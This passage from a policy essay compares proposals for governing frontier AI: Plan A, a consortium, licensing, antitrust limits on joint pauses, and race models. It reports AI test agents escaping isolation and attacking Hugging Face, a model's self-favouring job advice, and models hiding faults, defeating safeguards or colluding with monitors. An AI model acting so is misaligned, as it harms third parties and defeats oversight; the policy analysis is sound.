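This reply works well for theft, misuse and carelessness. It works less well if a model can hide its faults from testers or defeat its safeguards, because then extra time and better security may not help. Scher and colleagues reject joint projects for now on similar grounds, arguing that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

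Careful handling may determine whether models within some range of capability are safe. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), expects secure data centres to contain models at about the level of the best human experts, but not superintelligence. If he is right, the dilemma fails for models in that range but holds for anything well above it. A consortium would still need to know when its models were about to exceed that range, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict this.

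The proposed bans also leave room for some training above the limit. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for ending the ban, including the creation of a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution. They therefore object to starting such a project before alignment research has succeeded, but might accept one afterwards.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would let the council, by a two-thirds vote, permit runs above 10^24 FLOP during the ban for uses such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests. Such an exception applies to a kind of work, so developers in any member state could apply to do it, whereas an exemption for MAGIC would belong to one institution. The difference could be small in practice if the council kept approving the same few applicants.

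### A limit that rises for everyone

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, describes Plan A year by year and recommends it. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The hosts of the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) report that the scenario's authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

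The United States and China would begin by moving almost all AI chips into data centres that both countries can inspect. Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training models there and selling them. Each government, rather than one global regulator, would regulate its own companies, and each could check what the other country's companies were doing.

Data centres that serve customers would keep conversations private, roughly as they do now. Those that train models would publish their activity, so anyone could see a model's design, training methods and alignment techniques.

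The two governments would limit how capable models may be, and would raise that limit at the same rate and at the same time. The limit restricts what a model can do but lets training runs grow, so it differs from a per-run cap. In the scenario, most progress comes from additional compute, while governments try to slow the improvement of algorithms. Scher and colleagues would restrict both compute and algorithmic progress.

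In the mid-2030s, when AI can match top human experts in nearly every profession, the governments stop raising the limit. They then use very large numbers of these AIs, under close supervision, to research how to align more powerful ones. If that research doesn't succeed, the pause can continue indefinitely.

More computing power also makes a collapse of the agreement more dangerous, because both countries would have far more chips for a race than when they signed it. Kokotajlo therefore wants them to be able to destroy any data centres built since. Each could hold a switch that disables the other's new chips, or each could build where the other can easily reach, with the United States building in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada.

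Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting longer. Arms control agreements often collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project with a few hidden chips would eventually catch up, and cheaper hardware would make such projects easier to hide. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might be too short, because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

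Both sides are comparing how long alignment will take with how long governments will keep an agreement, and neither length is known. If alignment takes thirty years and agreements last fifteen, neither plan works. Kokotajlo himself gives Plan A about a 15 per cent chance of ending in total catastrophe, and he told critics that a complete shutdown might be better.

### Why its authors want many developers

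Supporters of a single project regard every additional developer as a risk, but Kokotajlo wants more companies and countries to reach the frontier, mainly because he fears what one to three companies could do if they controlled all the best models. The companies' leaders could choose the models' values in private, take over most of the world's paid work and eventually command armies of robots.

He thinks a company could also influence an election without anyone noticing. He cites an experiment in which researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude to help someone choose between a better-paid job and one they cared about more. Claude was more likely to recommend the better-paid job if it was at Anthropic than if it was at OpenAI. The effect was small, but millions of voters may soon ask the same few models about the news.

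Competition would limit this kind of power. If twenty companies sold equally good models and published how they had trained them, customers could leave a company whose model was biased. Kokotajlo compares the published information to the ingredients list on a food packet. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would spread power across more companies and countries. This should also make war less likely, because no government would see a rival gain an overwhelming lead.

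Having several developers may also help keep AI under control. In Alexander's account, AIs from other companies and countries watch everything a model does and report suspicious behaviour to humans. A model may be less likely to conspire with a monitor that another developer trained. A single project could train several models separately, but they would come from the same staff and probably share some mistakes.

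Kokotajlo expects the other rules to lead many companies to enter the field, because those that are behind could copy published methods and the leaders couldn't stay ahead by using AI to speed up their own research. He doesn't propose a minimum or maximum number of developers. The United States and China would still inspect every large data centre, so only companies willing to work under that supervision could enter.

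Publishing the methods may also help the wrong people. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader argued that somebody would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Inspecting large data centres would not stop anyone from using it. The reader proposed restricting access to advanced work to researchers with security clearances, punishing leaks as serious crimes, and stationing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones.

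Another reader pointed out that both governments would then know about such an algorithm, and each could use it in a secret project. Kokotajlo added that the public needs to know about research to judge whether companies are being safe, although he would consider tighter restrictions if governments would adopt them. The objection remains serious because the published information that helps an honest company in India catch up would also help a hidden laboratory, and Plan A has no way to give it only to the honest company.

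Companies may also refuse to publish so much. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes a more limited system in which outside auditors inspect the work. Its author, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, warns that anything less than full transparency would make it harder to know whether to trust the most powerful models. Auditing would also help other companies catch up less than publication would, so Plan A would lose part of its protection against concentrated power.

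### What happens when the two governments disagree

Governments under Plan A would repeatedly have to decide which kinds of training are too dangerous. In the scenario, for example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI learn new skills on the job. This would be extremely valuable, but a model that was tested before release could become dangerous afterwards. Chinese regulators want to allow it and American regulators want to ban it. The American president and Xi Jinping argue, bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

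The scenario's general rule is that a practice becomes illegal everywhere when "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" consider it unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, argues that this is not a procedure. A normal agreement narrows what the parties can fight about. The World Trade Organization has a system for settling disputes so that the stronger country doesn't automatically win. Under Plan A, the final step in a dispute is for one country to destroy the other's computing power and lose its own in return. The critic doubts that either government would accept that risk without first knowing how they would settle disagreements.

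The critic also thinks this gap will be hard to fill. Two countries have no tiebreaker, and neither would want to give the deciding vote to a third. There is also no obvious signal for when to use the threat. Radar can detect a nuclear missile launch, but experts would disagree about whether a training run had become dangerous. A government might also use the threat for some other purpose. For example, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did, China could gain by destroying both countries' chips.

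Kokotajlo replied that his team had discussed how much structure to include and still thought it had made the right choice. He would accept a better system if somebody proposed one, but he considers research transparency and mutual deterrence a significant improvement on no agreement, even if governments have to handle each dispute as it comes. He told 80,000 Hours that he envisioned something like the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Their officials negotiated constantly and spied on each other without first agreeing on a complete set of rules.

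That alliance is only partly reassuring, because the two countries had a common enemy that was already attacking them. Kokotajlo would answer that uncontrolled AI is also a common enemy. But in his own example, Chinese regulators disagree with the Americans because they don't believe continual learning is dangerous. His reply shows that Plan A could be better than no agreement, but it doesn't address the critic's other point, that governments may refuse to sign an agreement with so few rules.

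A useful first rule would specify what happens when talks fail. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP can't go ahead without approval from the coalition's authorities. Plan A would presumably work the same way for the common capability limit, which stays where it is until both governments agree to raise it. But a new training method such as continual learning seems to remain legal until they agree to ban it. Making new methods illegal until both governments approve them would remove some of the need for threats, but it would also let either country block research just to hurt the other's companies.

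### Equality when two countries set the limit

An American company and a Brazilian company would face the same limit under either proposal, but the American government would have much more influence over it than the Brazilian government. Scher and colleagues propose an executive council that would begin with only the United States and China and could later add other powerful states. They argue that these two countries matter most to any AI agreement, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. Alexander expects other countries to become "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" under Plan A. They would receive data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules.

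The same limit also affects countries differently. According to figures from Abecassis and colleagues, the United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity, so under a fixed cap it could still run far more copies of existing models than anyone else. If the two governments raised the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, the new limit would apply to everyone, but most countries would gain nothing because a 116-day run at that level takes 250,000 H100s.

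Plan A deals with some of this inequality. Other countries could read the research and use the models. Governments would also limit economic growth as well as AI capability, because a common limit on AI would not stop one economy from far outgrowing another. In Alexander's example, if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, after ten years the American economy would be nine times larger relative to China's than at the start.

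The leading country gives up the most under an equal limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead in AI under their agreement, and Alexander thinks China might sign because an enforced tie is better than losing. The critic on LessWrong is less sure that China expects to lose, since Chinese models are only about eight months behind and China leads in batteries, robots and many other industries. Kokotajlo replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want the agreement.

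Both proposals therefore differ from a two-tier order, in which a few members may lawfully do what all the others have given up. The United States and China would have to obey the limit they set, and their companies would lose the most from it. But the two governments could also decide when to raise it, and could wait until their own companies were ready to benefit. The 15-member council in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would give smaller countries enough votes to prevent this, but the United States and China might refuse to join for that reason.

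## The view that entry should not be licensed

Opponents of licensing expect companies to be as self-interested as governments, which could time a common limit to suit their own companies. A firm that helps write entry rules may write them to keep competitors out. Some opponents also argue that wide access to AI makes people safer, or that governments should regulate how people use AI rather than who trains it. Most of them are writing about American law, not an international cap. Someone could accept a cap on each training run and still want anyone to be free to train up to it.

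### What a scarce licence is worth

A fixed number of licences creates a monopoly rent, profit that a firm earns only because the law keeps competitors out. Suppose customers spend $4 billion a year on models trained near the ceiling, and each developer's costs are $200 million a year, including an ordinary return for its investors. If anyone may enter, firms keep joining until about twenty share the market and each just covers its costs. If the government issues only five licences, each holder earns a rent of $600 million a year.

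| Developers | Revenue each | Costs each | Rent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (about 20) | $200 million | $200 million | None |
| 6 | $667 million | $200 million | $467 million |
| 5 | $800 million | $200 million | $600 million |

A sixth licence would cost the five holders $667 million a year between them. They could therefore spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year lobbying against it and still be better off. The example assumes that customers spend the same amount however many firms there are, but five firms might also raise their prices.

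New York City has limited the number of its yellow taxis since 1937. The permit, called a medallion, originally cost $10, and by 2014 some sold for more than $1 million. Many later owners earned no unusual profit because they had paid market price for their medallions, often with borrowed money. But they still had good reason to oppose new ones. Prices collapsed once Uber and Lyft could compete without medallions.

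A government could auction AI licences and collect most of the rent for the public. In the example, the five rents add up to $3 billion a year. Free entry has a cost too, because the fifteen excluded firms would have spent the same amount training similar models. But the winners of an auction would still want to prevent a sixth licence, just as the taxi owners did, and the treasury would gain from keeping licences scarce. A standards-based licence creates no such rent, because every qualified applicant gets one.

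### Rules that the leading companies want

Critics think that rules that set no fixed number of developers can still keep newcomers out. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down together and asked for a limited waiver of competition law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said soon after that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, which competes with the companies he criticises, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules. By 7 October the Trump administration had joined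 the critics, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Standards are most likely to exclude small firms through compliance costs. If meeting a standard costs $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.5 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while one with revenue of $200 million spends 25 per cent. A fixed threshold also covers more firms over time. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that it will eventually cover firms too small to comply. The European Union may already have this problem. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the AI Act's threshold within months.

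Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a plan in July 2026 that exempts start-ups and academic systems. He proposes a standards body like Finra, the private organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. According to TechCentral, AI companies would fund the body, and most of its board members would be independent technical experts. It would test frontier models for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and deception. At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass the tests before its developer could sell it in the United States.

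Any number of developers could submit models, so the plan does not limit entry. The exemption for start-ups makes sense while only very large companies can reach the frontier. It would become a loophole under a low per-run cap, because a start-up could then train a model as large as Google's.

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, doubts that such a body can work while membership is voluntary. Amodei prefers a public agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. An October 2026 essay in Common Dreams would go further by requiring a federal licence before any frontier developer could sell shares to the public. Companies already on the stock market, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, would need a licence too. The conditions would include independent testing, a public power to pause training, and insurance proportional to the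 harm a model could do. The essay sets no maximum number of licences, but its insurance condition would favour incumbents, because a company like Anthropic, which may soon be worth nearly $2 trillion, could set aside money for a disaster far more easily than a new firm.

A public agency would depend less on the companies and more on whichever government is in power. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary placed two new Anthropic models under export controls, days after their release. Anthropic had to switch them off worldwide and restored access two weeks later, after negotiations that it said followed no rules. Critics of licensing can cite this as a warning against giving officials control over AI. But the government acted without any licensing law, and a law with published criteria and a right of appeal might have protected Anthropic better.

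### Security through wide access

Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese laboratory Zhipu, told his staff in July 2026 that real security comes from broad participation and oversight, not technological barriers. Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies* quotes his aim of making frontier capabilities "as open and widely accessible as possible". Zhipu had published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model, so anyone could download it and build products on it.

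Zhipu used an incident from that month as an example. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment, and that hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Zhipu's account in IT之家's *智谱：开源即模型可以被自主部署* (2026), Hugging Face then needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but commercial closed models refused to process logs containing real attack code and passwords, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours rather than days.

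The incident is better evidence for open weights than for free entry. A licensed developer could publish its weights, and one good open model would have been enough for Hugging Face. A closed supplier could also relax its restrictions for verified security teams. Free entry matters if every licensed developer would otherwise keep its models closed, because customers would then have no alternative.

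Zhipu has since accepted some barriers. Inc. Russia reported in August that the company would delay publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for up to two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. Zhipu also offered open-source programmers free security audits and free use of the model, on the principle that the best defences should be available to everyone.

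Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed argument for wide access. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that governments should invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, instead of trying to keep AI away from dangerous people. Software that finds security flaws faster than any human has been freely available for years. Defenders used it to repair their own systems, and knowing those systems better gave them an advantage over attackers. They concede that the early internet was much less orderly, and that teenagers brought down major shopping sites.

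They also think restrictions will keep expanding, because effective control over dangerous models would require governments to restrict open weights, online access and perhaps research. The US government once restricted encryption software in a similar way and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. Courts and later governments removed most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

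Kapoor and Narayanan write that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and that rivals can match the best models within months. Supporters of a compute cap reply that chips are such a bottleneck, because only a few factories can make the ones that large training runs need. The gap is also short partly because Chinese developers are free to train. A treaty binding both China and the United States would slow the leaders and their rivals. But a cheaper training method could still make the restrictions ineffective, and a country that had relied on them would have neglected its other defences.

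Resilience works best against misuse by people. Better software and checks on orders for synthetic DNA would make many attacks harder for any attacker, but they offer less protection against an AI system that escapes human control and can find a way around each defence. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this risk justifies drastic measures. Their earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. Scher and colleagues expect superintelligence to be nothing like those technologies, so the two sides disagree mainly about what AI will become.

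Other writers accept more of the danger but do not support a strict lockdown. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees that advanced AI could help terrorists cause a catastrophe and that nobody can reliably stop them today, but rejects strict nonproliferation as the answer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) supports open weights where developers and governments can test models, monitor their use and respond to abuse. A standards-based licence could set those conditions and admit anyone who met them.

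### Regulating uses instead of training

A bank that uses AI to discriminate against borrowers does the same harm whether its model took 10^22 or 10^26 FLOP to train. Advocates of use-based regulation would therefore apply the law to the bank, not the developer. As Ball and Ramakrishnan summarise the argument, developers could then experiment without needing a licence or having to meet numerous technical standards. Regulators would also not have to guess from the size of a training run which models will be dangerous.

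Reasoning models have made that guess harder, and Ball points out that many compute thresholds failed to cover the first of them. This is a good reason to distrust such thresholds, but it is as much an objection to the per-run cap itself as to licences for training below it.

Ball still thinks that regulating uses is not enough, because only the developer can check a model's training data or research how to control it. He proposes voluntary certification. The government would authorise several private bodies to inspect developers, and a certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Anyone could train without a certificate, so entry would stay open, but a reckless developer could avoid inspection.

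The attack on Hugging Face is a serious problem for use-based regulation because it happened during testing, when OpenAI had no customers for the main model involved and so there was no use to regulate. Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer, explained in September 2026 that European law has a similar gap, since the AI Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before a product goes on the market. Hassabis's standards body could also get involved too late, since companies would share their models only in the last month before release. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies, where they could watch training and testing as it happens.

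Defenders of use-based regulation can reply that hacking is already illegal, and that a developer who has to pay for the damage will be more careful next time. This works for harms a company can afford to pay for. The essay in Common Dreams argues that it fails for a catastrophe, which no insurance can repair, so the law has to act before one happens. This argument justifies inspecting every developer whose models might be dangerous, but not refusing a sixth developer who passes.

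### When competitors agree to slow down

Amodei cited the July incident when he called for a coordinated slowdown on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Hassabis publicly supported him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to give customers less for their money. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation.

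Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, an approach known as the rule of reason. But they treat some agreements between competitors as illegal per se, meaning they will not consider any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a court might put a joint pause in this category.

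Safety may not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a safety defence in an AI case, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product.

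The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. If each company decides on its own to pause, there is no agreement to challenge. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells them when to stop, the arrangement is easier to defend but still links their decisions. A formal pact carries the most risk. The features that would make it effective, such as inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help prove in court that an agreement existed. A company that lost in court could have to pay three times the damage.

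Exchanging safety information is much less risky. According to The Indian Express, several experts pointed to an earlier official statement that companies may share cybersecurity information. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill from July 2026, would exempt agreements made only to reduce certain AI security risks, including backdoors and manipulated data. A wider exemption looks unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one for companies this powerful.

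European law makes a similar distinction. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Huijts thinks companies could discuss common safety standards, as long as the standards do not keep other firms from entering the market or growing. By this reasoning, companies could probably agree on how to test a model for hacking skills if newcomers could use the same test. An agreement not to train above 10^26 FLOP this year would limit output, and an agreement to deal only with the five existing developers would limit entry.

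Agreements to restrict quality can also break European law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond what the law required. AI companies that agreed to release weaker models would have a better motive, but they too would be agreeing not to improve their products.

Felstead points out that a statute would largely remove the problem in the United States, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring with each other. A compute cap in national law would therefore be much safer for them than a private promise to stay below the same number. A legislature could also fix the number of developers, which the companies could not safely settle among themselves.

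## Whether fewer developers would make a disaster less likely

A legislature that fixed the number of developers would be assuming that each extra one adds danger. Suppose each of N developers has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and their failures are independent. The probability that at least one causes a catastrophe is then

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each developer independently has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6 per cent a year with five developers and 33 per cent with twenty. Over ten years, those chances rise to 64 and 98 per cent. The 2 per cent is only an example, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk per developer.

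By the same formula, twenty developers with an annual risk of 0.5 per cent each carry about the same total risk as five at 2 per cent each. If all twenty started at 2 per cent, a safety standard that cut each one's risk to a quarter would therefore reduce the total risk about as much as closing fifteen of them. Closing fifteen would increase the total risk only if it raised the annual risk of each remaining developer above 7.8 per cent, almost four times the starting level.

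In practice, failures are unlikely to be independent. Developers hire from the same small pool of researchers and use similar methods, so they may all miss the same flaw. The table below assumes that every developer still has a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, but that part of that risk comes from a flaw they all share.

| Source of each developer's 2% risk | 5 developers | 20 developers |
|---|---|---|
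| All its own | 9.6% | 33% |
| Three-quarters shared, one-quarter its own | 3.9% | 11% |
| All shared | 2% | 2% |

Cutting the number of developers from twenty to five lowers the risk by 24 percentage points in the first row, 7 in the second and none in the third. The calculation also assumes that p stays the same when N changes. Most research on the question is about why p might change.

### How a race erodes safety

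*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

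In this model, only the winning team can cause a disaster, so extra teams affect the risk by changing how much safety each team gives up, not by adding separate chances of failure.

A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures its enmity towards the others, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters. When μ is large, skill usually decides the race and cutting corners gains little, but a team can win by being reckless when μ is small.

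Each team picks the safety level that suits it best, given what the others pick. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is a greater chance of disaster if the team wins. Since it wins with probability 1/n, the expected cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

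s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if μ/(en) is more than 1. The number of teams doesn't affect the gain from cutting corners, but it does affect the cost, because a team in a crowded race is less likely to be the one whose AI fails. With μ and e both at 1, the probability of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the most risk. If everyone knows everything, only the gap between the best two teams matters. The leader's safety level is that gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, and the gap tends to shrink as more teams join. These are the probabilities of disaster from the model's formulas when e is 0.5:

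| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually raise the danger, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

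In every column, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has more reason to take risks. But when skill matters little and enmity between teams is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

### What later models change

The Armstrong model has no regulator, and each team makes a single choice. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed, and the risk of disaster rises. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a disaster caused by a rival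 would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

This supports limiting the number of developers, but the same model complicates the case for limiting their compute. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, giving each one more resources makes a disaster less likely, because firms spend part of the extra on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Adding a developer can also help in the model, because a public project that put safety before speed could encourage private firms to be more careful.

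Subsidising computing power can likewise make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with compute, according to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023). A government could also subsidise one developer so heavily that its competitors stopped taking risks to catch up. If one developer is much more careful than the others, it may be the best to subsidise. A regulator that can identify the careful developer may therefore do more to prevent a disaster than one that only limits the number of developers.

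Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares having fewer laboratories with making them all slow down. His model covers a period in which AI gradually takes over AI research. A laboratory that hurries is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a disaster at any laboratory ruins them all. It accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the industry's cumulative hazard, the sum of the risks over the whole period, by at least

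Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three laboratories, the required reduction is 0.083. If they agreed on a common pace, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only r, or 0.0025, because one of them would win the prize anyway.

| Case in Gan's model | Probability of catastrophe |
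|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories racing | 81% |
| Three laboratories racing | 75% |
| Three laboratories, one of which slows down alone | 57% |
| Two laboratories racing | 53% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 47% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule, with no limit on delay | 6% |

Removing one of three laboratories lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a common rule for all three lowers it by 69. Safety requirements alone do less. If every laboratory had to use 25 per cent of its compute for safety instead of 5 per cent, the risk would fall only to 54 per cent, because the laboratories would race faster in response. Licences that set safety standards but don't regulate speed have this problem.

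The exact numbers deserve little weight. The 75 per cent starting risk is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If the risk starts at 25 per cent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent. In the main version, Gan also assumes that extra laboratories add no danger if the pace stays the same. When he gives each laboratory a fixed hazard, laboratories may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

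### Gaps between rivals

The number of competitors may matter less than how close they are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. They also qualify the earlier result that information makes races more dangerous, because rivals that learn they are far apart compete less, though those that learn they are close may take more risks. A state that overestimates its rival may also neglect safety to catch up when it isn't behind.

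A small field with one developer desperate to catch up could be more dangerous than a larger field of evenly matched developers. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe over safe development more often than those who were ahead. Many chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk to themselves was 90 per cent. However, people playing a game may behave differently from companies or governments.

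Laggards don't always take the risk. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard waits until it has caught up before using a dangerous technology when rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is weak, but may not wait when rivals are very hostile. Stafford and Trager, in *The IAEA Solution*, show that a laggard may agree to stay out of one technology in return for the leader's other discoveries. Such a bargain would reduce the number of developers without a fixed number of licences.

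Competitors can also restrain each other if they fear the same disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can race, slow down or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. Both firms race if the risk is low, slow down out of self-interest if it is high, and may do either if it is in between. Restraint is harder when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a long lead before its rival responds.

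Two firms should be able to monitor each other more easily than twenty could, which is a reason to expect more restraint in a small field. But Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, so they don't test this. Firms in a larger field might also show restraint if an inspector published everyone's progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition doesn't always reduce safety, since legal liability and the value of reliable products can increase it.

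### When the most optimistic developer decides

More developers can mean more danger even if none of them is racing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. If each relies on personal judgement, someone will act too often, because only one person has to underestimate the harm. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

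Suppose a training method is too dangerous to use, and each developer has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one will use it is 23 per cent with five developers and 64 per cent with twenty. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* includes the introduction of rabbits to Australia among its historical examples of this problem.

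Developers could also lower the risk without reducing their number, by discussing the decision first or agreeing to follow a vote. If five developers were bound by a majority vote, the chance of wrongly using the method would fall from 23 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. That figure holds only if their errors are independent, and a vote wouldn't prevent a mistake based on a belief shared across the field. Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite problem. If each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a safe method, five developers would block 23 per cent of safe methods.

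Some people doubt that acting alone is usually harmful. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Whistleblowers and dissenting scientists have often been right to ignore the majority. But people who acted alone in the past could rarely cause damage on the scale that treaty drafters fear, so a good historical record would be only weak evidence that developers should be free to act alone.

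A per-run compute cap already makes training above the ceiling a collective decision. Below the ceiling, each developer still decides for itself whether to release a model's weights or try an unfamiliar training method. A single release may give everyone a dangerous model, so limiting the number of developers helps only if the licensed ones are careful about what they publish.

### How much of the race a cap removes

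If the ceiling keeps every model below the level at which AI could give its owner a decisive advantage, the winner of a race earns ordinary profits. The results of Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that this would make the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues didn't model a cap, but in their formula it would have two opposite effects. Coming second would matter less, which lowers e. But teams would be closer in capability, because none could get ahead with a larger training run, and this lowers μ. Since safety equals μ/(en) when teams know nobody's capability, halving both e and μ would leave safety unchanged. The cap helps in this model only if it lowers e by a larger proportion than μ.

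Developers could still compete over algorithms, further training of existing models and the number of copies they run. A race for better algorithms could lead to dangerous models without anyone breaking the cap. Such a race would also be easier to hide than a large training run, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder when racing is easier to hide.

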